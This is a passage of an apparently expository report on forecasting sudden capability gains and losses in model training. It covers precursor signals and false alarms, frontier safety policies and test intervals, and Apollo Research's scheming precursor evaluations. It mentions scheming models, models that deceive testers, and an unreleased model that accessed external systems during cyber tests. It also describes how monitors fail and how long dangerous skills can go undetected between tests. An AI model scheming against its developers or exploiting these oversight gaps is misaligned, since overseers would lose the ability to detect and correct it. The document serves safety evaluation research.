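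### Runs in which the order is reversed

Models sometimes rely on their weights before they learn from context. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) trained four-layer transformers to predict points on a wave from ten examples. The wave changed gradually during training, so its recent shape helped predict the next one. The models first relied on the shape stored in their weights, and later on the examples in the prompt.

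The researchers suggest that a model first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. They measured this by training models in settings that strongly favoured one strategy and adding up the loss over the whole run. Storing the shape in the weights had the lower total loss on the wave task, but learning from context had the lower total when there were 1,623 handwritten characters to memorize.

They then reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which made memorizing much easier. When labels almost never changed during training and the prompt's labels were right 95% of the time, models trained on all 1,623 characters relied on context from the start, while those trained on 100 relied first on their weights and later switched to context. A forecaster who had seen in-context learning come first in the larger task would have predicted the wrong order for the smaller one.

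*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar dependence on the data. The models had to infer a linear relationship from examples, with each relationship drawn from a fixed set. When the set was of intermediate size, the models first learned a general method that also worked on relationships outside the set, then specialized in the ones they had seen and got worse at the others. When the set was very large, the general method was already close to the best possible, so specializing brought little benefit.

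Carroll and colleagues explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that shifts during training. The model learns the general method first because it is simpler, then replaces it with a more complex method once that method's lower loss matters more. This agrees with the idea that models learn simpler strategies first. It also gives forecasters a reason to doubt that a high score on a general skill will last if the model could still reduce its training loss by replacing that skill with something more specialized.

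### Methods that assume a skill stays

Several common forecasting methods don't allow for such losses. A curve that levels off cannot turn downwards, however many early checkpoints the forecaster uses to fit it. A forecaster could choose a curve with a peak, but checkpoints from before the peak contain little information about when the decline will begin or how far it will go.

The binary search that Baherwani and colleagues used can also miss a skill that a model learns and then loses. They first checked whether the finished model had the skill, and that check would classify the pronoun rule as never learned. The search could fail even without the check. If a model has a skill only from 10% to 40% of the way through training, a search that starts at the midpoint will find a failure there, move to later checkpoints and never detect the skill. Finding out whether a model ever had a skill requires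 tests spread across the whole run.

Howe counts copying as acquired once a run reaches a fixed score in two consecutive tests. This clearly dates the skill's onset but doesn't measure how long the skill lasts. He first defined onset as the point where a run reached half its own maximum score, but abandoned that rule after a late outlier distorted it in one run. With a fixed score, later results can't move the onset date. To detect a loss, the tester would have to keep applying the same criterion after onset.

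The forecaster could report how often skills survived in comparable runs. In Li and Sreedhar's study, the rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web-text runs, although not every web run had learned it in the first place. Pooling all 18 runs would give a survival rate of 50%, which describes neither group. Comparable runs therefore need similar training text as well as a similar model.

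### Evidence from public models and larger runs

Li and Sreedhar repeated their pronoun test on checkpoints of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on OLMo-1B. All six models learned the rule early, but the smaller Pythia models later lost it while still passing the control items. The smallest model ended with the deepest collapse, and models with 410 million parameters or more did not collapse. The rank correlation between size and final depth was 0.894, in the direction they had predicted. Their prediction of how far the 70-million-parameter model would fall missed by 0.008, and their prediction about which cases would lie near the boundary also failed.

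The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so the frequency of supporting examples alone cannot explain why some kept the rule and others lost it. Model size, or something that changes with it, must also matter. A larger model may therefore keep a rule with fewer supporting examples. With one run per size, though, we can't tell how much the result would vary between seeds.

The induction heads that let the smallest Pythia model copy from earlier text also weakened during training. Howe measured how strongly the model's best head attended to the correct earlier position in repeated random sequences. The score jumped to 0.93 when induction first appeared, but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, about 22% of the way through the run. A forecaster who tested the model just after the jump would have expected the score to stay near 0.93, which was 0.57 too high.

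The loss is partial, and attention is not the same as copying. Several weaker heads could together preserve much of the model's ability to copy. But Howe used the highest score of any head at each checkpoint, so the decline can't come only from one strong head replacing another. Xu found such replacements in three models with about a billion parameters, where the number of induction heads settled early but which heads they were kept changing. Someone who followed a single head in those models could have mistaken a replacement for a loss of the skill.

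Several findings suggest that large models lose fewer skills this way. The pronoun rule survived in the larger Pythia models, and in-context learning faded more slowly in wider transformers. In the 2025 study, it also faded much more slowly in 12-layer models than in two-layer ones, and had not disappeared by the end of training. Ordinary language also has many rare words and very uneven word frequencies, both of which delayed the decline in the image task. Baherwani and colleagues found that simple skills, once learned, persisted in the Pythia runs they tested.

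A slower decline may still matter in a longer run. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model and 730 for the 410-million-parameter model. We can't tell from these runs whether the larger model kept the pronoun rule because of its size or because it was trained on fewer tokens per parameter. If the token ratio is the reason, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens could face a similar risk to the smallest Pythia model. Singh and colleagues raised the same concern in 2023 about developers who train small models for unusually long periods to reduce running costs.

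The larger models also passed a test of a very common rule. A skill with few examples in the training text could be as fragile in a large model as the pronoun rule was in a small one, but nobody in these studies tested rare skills at that scale. Li and Sreedhar edited training text only for their 11.5-million-parameter models, and neither study of fading in-context learning involved a large language model trained on ordinary text. The evidence is strong enough to justify retesting important skills after they appear, but too limited to estimate how often a large model will lose one.

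## Forecasting a sudden gain from internal signals

When a test score stays flat until it jumps, a forecaster can look inside the model for a precursor, a signal that changes before the skill appears. The previous-token head forms before copying does, and the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues moved thousands of epochs before their network generalized. But so much changes during training that a researcher looking back at a run will nearly always find something that moved before the jump. It is harder to show that it would have given a useful warning at the time.

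Howe tested this for copying. His single-author preprint covers only very small networks, because he trained every model on one consumer graphics card. It is still the most complete attempt to score such warnings as forecasts.

### How to score a warning

In Howe's protocol, a monitor reads a run's log during training and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the onset of the skill. An alarm raised after the onset has no lead time, and a run in which the model acquires the skill without an alarm counts as a miss.

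Howe also checks whether runs with earlier alarms have earlier onsets, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the two orders match exactly. He reports the correlation alongside the lead time because a monitor that always goes off at the moment of onset would rank the runs perfectly but give no advance warning.

To measure false alarms, Howe built blocked runs, in which copying could not develop. In some, he removed all repetition from the training text, so the model had nothing to learn copying from. In others, he used one-layer models, which cannot form the usual induction circuit. The false-alarm rate is the share of blocked runs in which the monitor goes off. Runs that stopped too early are poor examples because the skill may have been developing, in which case the alarm was right.

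He recorded his rules and thresholds in a public code repository before training the test runs, and scored each test once. The repository's timestamps are the only evidence that the rules came first, because no outside body held the plans.

### Thirty runs with different seeds

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some passages repeat. Copying reached Howe's 2-nat threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts the same step for all 30 runs because they share a batch size and a context size.

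Howe's alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. He compared it with two signals that can be measured without knowing the circuit.

| Signal | Rank correlation with onset | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early rise in copying | −0.03 | no useful timing |

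The loss threshold was the best one Howe could find in hindsight, but in at least one run the loss still crossed it 25 steps after the onset. The threshold ranks the runs well because the loss falls when copying begins, so it mostly detects a jump already in progress. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone. The head did not outperform the loss on that measure, and he reports his prediction as a failure.

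To get an interval, he measured the delay between alarm and onset in 15 of the runs, then tested the interval on the other 15. He forecast that copying would begin 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150. The interval was meant to contain 90% of onsets, and it contained all 15.

A forecaster who had seen the 30 onset steps but had no internal signals from the next model could say, before training started, that copying would probably arrive between steps 5,650 and 7,400, an interval of 1,750 steps. The alarm narrows the interval to 300 steps, but only after about 85% of the steps before onset have passed. The spread between seeds was modest. The slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, and Howe had set 1.3 as the minimum for a meaningful test.

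None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm. The previous-token head's score never rose above 0.061, although Howe had expected the head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms. In this language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so the token before it helps only when passages repeat.

### The same rule in new settings

Howe then froze the rule and applied it to new runs with different settings. After two of these tests, he replaced the fixed delay with a multiple of the alarm time, for reasons given below, and tested the new version too.

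| What changed | Forecast interval for the onset | Onsets inside | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | none |

The delay between the alarm and the onset did not stay fixed when Howe changed how fast the models learned. It more than doubled when he halved either the learning rate or the batch size. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the onset. The onset therefore comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step (1 / 0.843). Across the 80 runs, this ratio ranged from 1.11 to 1.36.

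If the alarm goes off at step 12,000 in a slow run, the new rule forecasts copying at about step 14,280, with an interval from 13,320 to 16,320. The old rule's interval would have been 12,825 to 13,125, which ends before the new one begins. For an alarm at step 5,500, typical of the original runs, the new rule forecasts step 6,545 and the old rule forecasts step 6,475. Because the forecasts are so close there, the old rule could pass its two tests even though it does not hold in general.

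The more general rule is also much less precise. With an alarm at step 5,500, its interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, a width of 1,375 steps. The earliest and latest of the 30 onsets were only 1,750 steps apart, so a developer who has already trained many runs with the same settings would gain little from the rule. It is more useful for a new configuration, where no earlier onsets exist.

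A wide interval is also easy to hit. Even if the interval contained only 60% of onsets, all five would fall inside it about 8% of the time. But the five actual ratios lay between 1.16 and 1.23, which gives some support to the figure of 1.19 itself. Howe has no explanation for why the alarm comes about five-sixths of the way through the wait, and he leaves open whether the fraction would be the same for other skills or architectures.

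Public models support the order of events, with the previous-token head forming before the model can copy, but they cannot be used to test the factor between the two onset times. In OLMo-2, the previous-token score was 0.22 after 1 billion tokens, when repetition did not yet help the model at all. The model could copy by the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion tokens, so copying could have begun anywhere in that 21-fold range. First-generation OLMo and Pythia models also formed the head before they could copy.

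### False alarms in ten out of ten blocked runs

The first artificial language was an easy test for the alarm because a previous-token head was useful only for copying. In ordinary text, the previous word helps with many other predictions. Howe therefore built a language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one, and predicted that his alarm would fail.

In all ten blocked runs, the previous-token head crossed the threshold between steps 650 and 4,400 because it helped with the ordinary task. In each case, the rule would have forecast a skill that the model could not acquire. The head is a necessary part of the usual copying circuit, but its presence doesn't show that the rest of the circuit will form.

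Howe had also registered a stricter alarm, which goes off only if the head has formed and the copying score has begun to rise in the same test. The copying score alone briefly gave false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined signal gave none in the ten blocked runs of the new language or the ten repetition-free runs of the old one. In ten runs of the new language where the model learned to copy, the combined signal ranked the onsets in the correct order and preceded them by a median of 1,900 steps. The early copying score could not predict when the onset would come in the first experiment, but here it helped show what the head was useful for.

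Zero false alarms in ten runs does not rule out a high false-alarm rate, because a true rate of 26% would produce that result one time in 20. Howe counts 33 blocked runs in total without a false alarm from a suitable signal, a result that a true rate of about 9% would produce one time in 20. At that rate, a developer monitoring 50 skills that a model was never going to learn would expect four or five false alarms.

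Building a fair test of this kind is difficult. Howe's first two attempts at the new language failed. One was unlearnable, so the previous-token head had no use, and the other gave the models so much else to learn that they did not learn to copy before training ended. The repair also relied on knowing how the copying circuit works. For most skills that worry safety researchers, nobody knows which components form first.

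### Monitors that went blind when training changed

Before the copying experiments, Howe tried similar methods on 466 runs with delayed generalization, in modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. In some runs, changes to training made generalization arrive up to about 100 times earlier or later.

In ordinary digit runs, a monitor that combined several internal signals predicted generalization a median of 10,400 steps ahead, or 60% of the delay before generalization. It gave no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. One signal was the overall size of the weights, which shrinks before generalization in ordinary runs and so indicates how far a run has progressed.

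Howe then tested the monitor on networks whose weights he held at a size where ordinary networks never generalize, but these networks did. Weight size alone now gave a median lead of zero, and the combined monitor also failed. To avoid false alarms, it had learned to give no alarm at that weight size, so it gave none when generalization was coming. A monitor tuned on past runs could fail the same way after a developer changes the training recipe, and its output would look the same as on a safe run.

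A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps on the altered runs, but it was prone to false alarms in other sets of runs. Howe improved on this by combining the probe with a range of weight sizes that he took from his earlier work on the mechanism and did not refit to the new data. The combination kept a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no run. Thresholds fitted to either digits or arithmetic did not work on the other.

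Two other attempts failed outright. In one set of arithmetic runs, no monitor could keep its false-alarm rate below 5%, because some blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalizing. Howe also tested a probe that needed no labeled examples. It first gave a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in the study, but on new runs it gave false alarms for networks that never generalized. He concluded that it had mostly been detecting his changes to training.

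### Long leads that don't date the onset

Other researchers have found very early signals, some of which show why lead time alone can be misleading. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 small transformers on nine tasks involving multiplication and other operations on finite sets. All but one eventually generalized. The signal was a measure of agreement among a network's units, which rises when many of them respond most strongly to the same repeating pattern.

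Agreement usually rose before generalization, but the timing of the rise hardly helped predict when generalization would begin. Within a task, the rank correlation between the two times was only 0.18. In one task, the onset of generalization had a standard deviation of 208 steps across seeds, while the delay from the rise in agreement to the onset had a standard deviation of 816 steps. Predicting the average onset for every run would therefore have been more accurate than adding the average delay to the time when each run's agreement rose. The same was true in eight of the nine tasks.

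Sivasankar points out that the networks also memorized the training set before generalizing in all 179 successful runs, and by a wider average margin than the agreement signal. Almost anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before generalization. An earlier version of the paper called the signal both a cause and the earliest predictor of generalization, but Sivasankar withdrew both claims.

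The study also shows that detecting a precursor can depend on knowing how to order the possible answers. For multiplication, the pattern is easiest to see when the answers are listed as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so multiplying by 3 always moves one place along the list, with 5 leading back to 1. When Sivasankar read the networks' activity in the corresponding order for larger primes, lasting agreement appeared before generalization in 49 of 60 runs. With the answers in numerical order, the same activity gave a warning in only 2.

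A similar problem affects the warnings that Xu (2026) reports for two other tasks in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. Xu trains on two batches in one order, then in the opposite order from the same starting weights, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. A large difference means the first step changes the gradient for the second, which is a sign of curvature in the loss. The difference rose before generalization in every run where Xu could detect the rise, sometimes when less than 5% of the wait had passed.

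The warning appeared well before the networks generalized, but its timing did little to predict when they would. In all three runs that learned to track nested parentheses, it appeared at step 200, but the networks generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower learning rate, one run showed the warning at step 1,000 and generalized at step 44,000, while another showed it at step 13,500 and generalized at step 29,000.

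Xu fits a formula in which the lead, the onset time minus the warning time, grows slightly faster than the onset time. For a task that turns commands into actions, the fit explains 99% of the variation. But if the warning always comes very early, the lead is almost equal to the onset time, and a close fit is nearly guaranteed. A forecaster in the middle of a run doesn't know the onset time that the formula needs.

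The warning rule could also give false alarms. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature rose 30- to 50-fold even in networks that never generalized. The rule requires a tenfold rise and a minimum absolute level, so at least the first condition would not have distinguished these networks from ones that generalized. Xu found that adding noise to increase the measure made generalization come sooner on both new tasks, while suppressing the associated weight changes delayed or prevented it. The measure may therefore be close to the cause of generalization but still predict its timing poorly.

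Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, asked the easier question of whether a network will generalize at all. They trained transformers on arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps, using its variance after filtering out the slow downward trend. The settings with a particular pattern of early oscillation roughly matched those in which the network had generalized by step 10,000.

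If this holds up, a researcher could stop runs with unpromising settings after 4% of training. But the main evidence is a visual match between two maps, one of early oscillation and one of final accuracy. High learning rates also increase oscillation without leading to generalization. Notsawo and colleagues compared different settings, so their result doesn't show which of several runs with the same settings will generalize first.

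### Slower recovery before a transition

All these signals come from particular tasks or from trial and error. Researchers in ecology, climate science and epidemiology have looked for warnings that would work across many systems. Their best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a sudden change.

We can picture the system as a ball in a valley that random pushes keep disturbing. Near the bottom, the ball's distance *x* from its resting place changes as

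d*x*/d*t* = −*kx* + noise

where *k* is the curvature of the valley. The ball recovers from a push in a time proportional to 1/*k*, and the variance of its position is also proportional to 1/*k*. The correlation between two positions measured a time Δ apart is *e*^(−*k*Δ). If the valley gradually flattens, *k* approaches zero. Recovery then slows, fluctuations grow, and each position becomes more like the last. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review, describes the same signs, and notes that such indicators work well for some systems and poorly for others.

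The signs may not appear if the system can leave the valley before it flattens. Take a landscape with two valleys,

*V*(*x*) = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 − *hx*

where *h* is the tilt. With no tilt, the valleys are equally deep. As *h* increases, the right valley becomes deeper, and at *h* = 0.385 the left one disappears. The table follows a ball that starts in the left valley.

| Tilt (*h*) | Curvature of the left valley | Recovery time (1/*k*) | Variance compared with no tilt |
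|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

If the pushes are weak, the ball stays in the left valley until the valley has almost disappeared, and its fluctuations grow about tenfold before it leaves. If a strong push carries it over the ridge at a tilt of 0.20, the variance has risen by only half, which an observer could easily miss. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) calls the second case noise-induced tipping. It also describes rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too quickly for the system to keep up, and warns that slowing down may be weak or absent before either kind.

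Physicists make a related distinction between continuous (second-order) and first-order phase transitions. In a continuous transition, the old state flattens into the new one and produces the signs in the table's last row. In a first-order transition, a separate state becomes more stable than the old one, and the system can switch without either state flattening first.

Delayed generalization may be the kind of transition that comes with less warning. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, develops a theory of it for simplified networks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes the theory as having one valley for memorizing and another for the general rule, with the change coming when the second becomes more stable. If that is right, a forecaster can't count on fluctuations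 growing before the network generalizes. Other precursors could still exist, such as the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues.

Research outside machine learning also gives reason for caution. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed cases of abrupt shifts without slowing down and of slowing down without a shift. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show the warning signs but have no critical transition. Even for lakes, a standard subject in this field, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that the signals have limited applicability to real data.

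In training, the random pushes come mainly from the choice of text in each batch, and their effect on the weights depends on the learning rate. A planned change in the learning rate or batch size could therefore make the fluctuations grow or shrink even when no transition is near. Estimating the size of the fluctuations also takes many closely spaced readings, so the developer would have to record the losses during training rather than rely on checkpoints saved a thousand steps apart.

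### Losses that begin to move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a measure that works this way and doesn't require knowing the circuit behind a skill. They reason that a new skill affects many examples at once, so while the model is starting to learn it, the losses on those examples should begin to rise and fall together, perhaps before their average improves.

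The developer chooses a fixed set of examples, called the probe set, records the loss on each one at regular intervals, and keeps a sliding window of recent values. From these, they compute a covariance matrix, which shows how much each loss varies and how closely each pair moves together. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the amount of variation along independent directions. If one direction accounts for most of the variation, many losses are changing together.

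Hennick and Corlouer use the variance of these eigenvalues as their warning signal and call it the spectral heat capacity. They also track the participation ratio of the eigenvalues *λ*, (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*², which estimates how many independent movements are present. The table shows the calculations for an invented probe set of four examples, each with a loss variance of 1.

| Correlation between each pair of losses | Eigenvalues | Variance of the eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
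|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

The signal can rise even if the correlations stay the same. If all four losses in the middle row fluctuated twice as widely, every eigenvalue would be four times as large and their variance 16 times as large, at about 31, but the participation ratio would remain at 1.4. This sensitivity to size is useful if fluctuations grow before a transition, but a change in the learning rate could also set off an alarm. Checking the participation ratio would help tell the two apart.

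Hennick and Corlouer claim that the measure can warn of both continuous and first-order transitions. In a continuous transition, the landscape flattens, which lets the losses fluctuate more. In the first-order case they analyse, the network first turns towards a new direction in which the loss can fall, and only then moves far along it. The losses begin to move together during the turn, so the warning comes after the change has begun inside the network but before the skill works. Howe gets a similar warning from the previous-token head.

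They report that the signal rose ahead of known transitions in four settings: simple linear networks, delayed generalization, induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more broadly. The method also takes little compute, because it needs only the losses on the probe set.

Howe objects that the researchers report no lead time, calibration or false-alarm rate, and do not compare their signal with simpler ones. His own label-free probe looked excellent until he tried it on new runs, which makes the objection more serious, although the failure of a different probe is not direct evidence against theirs. But in each of their settings, the researchers already knew that a transition would occur and could look for a rise before it. A developer would also need to know how often the signal rises when no transition follows.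 A skill that improves gradually might also move many losses together.

The choice of examples also limits the method, as Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge. If no example in the probe set depends on the new skill, the losses on that set may show nothing unusual when the skill forms. Someone monitoring for a dangerous skill therefore still has to guess what it would look like and write examples of it, although they no longer have to know which attention heads would produce it. Howe's blocked runs would be a natural next test, particularly those in his second language, where a component of the copying circuit formed in every run but copying never emerged.

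## Testing for dangerous capabilities while a frontier model is trained

For most dangerous skills, no known internal signal reliably appears before the skill does, so developers have to test the model for the skill itself. Thorough tests take days or weeks, and a skill that appears between two tests goes unnoticed until the second one. Whether this delay matters depends on how often the developer tests, how quickly it can act on a result, and whether the model could do harm before its release.

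### What triggers a test

The companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, publish safety policies that describe when they test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists the timing and frequency of tests as an element these policies share. But the main rules let developers choose most of the intervals between tests.

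The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Anthropic used to run its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of fine-tuning. If a developer applied the fourfold rule within a single run, it might test after a sixteenth of the training, after a quarter and at the end, with no test during the three quarters of training between the last two.

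Version 3 of Anthropic's policy introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months, in addition to the system card that accompanies each new model. The reports cover all publicly deployed models. They cover internal models only if Anthropic decides that these could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. The three-to-six-month reporting schedule doesn't set when checkpoints are tested, and a whole training run could begin and end between two reports.

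OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High capability level. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whatever the deployment plans. Testing the finished model is therefore early enough to detect High capability, but the developer has to detect Critical capability during training. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place" during development, so such tests are allowed but not required.

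In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment at all stages of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company was also preparing a new version of its framework.

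Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to run "lighter-touch" tests at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of compute, a stage of development or a change in who has access. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them, and the code sets no maximum interval between tests. At a minimum, developers must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

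The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, published the most detailed account of industry practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Teams first decide which runs to watch, based on the planned compute, new methods and whether the model is meant to be a major release. During those runs, some developers track quick indicators such as benchmark scores or the model's loss on scientific text. If these differ greatly from the pattern of earlier models, the developers run more thorough tests. The forum calls it "challenging" to extrapolate final capabilities from early snapshots.

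No one seems to have published dangerous-capability scores from successive checkpoints of a single frontier training run. Outsiders therefore can't check whether such a score has ever jumped between two tests, or how well the trend in earlier scores would have predicted later ones.

### What a safety margin can cover

The EU code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the test, for tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability, and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

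We can calculate a margin if the score rises steadily. Suppose it rises by at most 2 percentage points a week, and the developer tests weekly and needs two weeks to assess a result and act on it. Three weeks then pass between one test and the action that follows the next, and the score can rise by 6 points in that time. The developer should therefore respond once the score is within 6 points of the dangerous level.

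For an abrupt gain, the same calculation gives a margin that is useless in practice. In the Pythia runs, the copying advantage at the last checkpoint tested before copying appeared was about 1% of the level at which Howe counted the skill as present. A warning set that low would also go off for models that never acquire the skill.

The code also requires developers to act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, and to estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk level. An estimate based on scores that have stayed flat so far would give them no reason to act before the scores jump.

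### Comparing the interval with the jump

Three lengths of time determine whether the developer can respond before the model has the dangerous skill. Let *W* be the time the model takes to go from the warning level to the dangerous level, *T* the interval between tests, and *R* the time from a test to effective action. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level just after a test, so action comes *T* + *R* later. The developer is always in time only if

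*T* + *R* ≤ *W*

If *W* is shorter than *R*, the developer is always too late. If *W* is between *R* and *T* + *R*, and the model is equally likely to pass the warning level at any point in the interval, the chance of being too late is (*T* + *R* − *W*) / *T*.

The next table applies this to a hypothetical run of 100 days. Pythia's copying jump took at most about 0.3% of training, which would be about 8 hours of this run. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a thorough assessment of a model near a threshold of concern takes a few days to a couple of weeks, so most rows include 14 days for assessment.

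| From warning to danger (*W*) | Interval between tests (*T*) | Time to act (*R*) | Chance of being too late | Longest time with the skill before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days | 14 days | 0% | none |
| 16 days | 7 days | 14 days | 71% | 5 days |
| 8 hours | 7 days | 14 days | 100% | 21 days |
| 8 hours | 1 day | 14 days | 100% | 15 days |
| 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0% | none |

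For the 8-hour jump, testing daily instead of weekly shortens the worst delay by only six days, because most of that delay comes from the two weeks of assessment. The last row assumes that a quick automated test pauses training as soon as the model passes the warning level, so the model can't improve further while experts assess it. But false alarms also pause training, and a developer who follows dozens of noisy tests will have many.

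Automatic pauses also need a test that detects the start of the jump. If the score stays at zero until the model has the skill, *W* is zero and no testing schedule is frequent enough. The developer then has to put safeguards in place before any test shows they are needed. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the option of adopting safeguards that would be sufficient for the whole range of plausible results.

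Discovering a dangerous capability late does less harm for some risks than for others. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to the model, so the forum considers it reasonable to test for this risk closer to release. An abrupt gain halfway through training then doesn't matter if the final test is good. But a model that can act on its own, deceive its testers or help a sophisticated thief who steals its weights could be dangerous during training, even if it would lose that ability by the end.

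Recent incidents show that a model could realistically cause harm before release. eWeek reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a month earlier, describes failures during limited internal use of another model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured these failures, and the company paused access to the model while it built new tests. Running the existing tests more often would not have solved this problem, because they measured the wrong things.

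### Tasks that need every step to succeed

Many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, take several steps that must all succeed. If a task has *k* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. A 20-step task therefore succeeds about 1% of the time if *p* is 0.8, 12% if it is 0.9 and 36% if it is 0.95.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described this steep climb for long answers, and a forecaster can handle it by measuring each step separately. The task is much harder to forecast if the model learns one required step abruptly. In the table, 19 steps improve smoothly, while the remaining one almost always fails until the fourth checkpoint.

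| Checkpoint | Each of 19 steps | Remaining step | Average over all steps | Whole task | Whole task if all 20 steps improved smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 76% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 85% | 1% | 81% | 0.05% | 4% |
| 3 | 90% | 1% | 86% | 0.14% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 36% | 36% |

A forecaster could fit a straight line to the logarithm of the whole-task success rate at the first three checkpoints. If all 20 steps improve smoothly, the line predicts 40% at the fourth, close to the actual 36%. With the missing step, it predicts 0.4%, which is too low by a factor of more than 80.

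Partial credit, which the Frontier Model Forum suggests as a possible earlier signal, can hide the missing step. At the third checkpoint, the average over all steps is 86%. If every step succeeded at that rate, the whole task would succeed about 4% of the time, about 30 times the true figure. Testers should therefore also look at the weakest step, which shows what the model still lacks, though not when the model will learn it.

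Real tasks can be easier than this calculation suggests. An agent (a model that acts through tools) may notice a failed step and try again. With one independent retry per step, an 80% success rate on each step rises to 96%, and success on the 20-step task rises from 1% to 44% without further training. A tester who forbids retries would badly underestimate such an agent. Retries hardly help when the agent lacks a skill, since a 1% success rate rises only to about 2%. But the agent may find a route that avoids the step, in which case the testers were wrong to list it as required.

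### Precursor tests for scheming

Developers also use precursor tests, which measure simpler skills that a dangerous one is supposed to require. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with those of developers or users. It designed its precursor tests in May 2024 and published direct tests of scheming that December. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines how well the precursor tests worked.

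The precursor tests measured whether an agent could reason about itself and about what others know. In one, the agent has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambles that word in everything the agent writes. To succeed, the agent must notice this and edit the filter's list of blocked words. Each task has easy, medium and hard versions, which differ in how many hints they contain. Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models.

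A useful precursor would have a threshold that every model reaches before it does well on the scheming tests. Apollo Research tried a hundred pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty, but the pairs with few misses were often nearly trivial, for example because the scheming threshold was as high as 85%. Models mostly scored higher on the precursors than on scheming in the easy and medium versions, as they must for a precursor to give warning, but not in the hard versions.

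The hard versions often depended on one unexpected insight, such as realizing that something was changing the agent's own output. Even very capable models often failed to check for this and scored zero. As in the 20-step example, a single missing step can hide how close a model is to success. The easy versions predicted scheming scores somewhat better, but Apollo Research considered the predictions overall clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. It recommends testing the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

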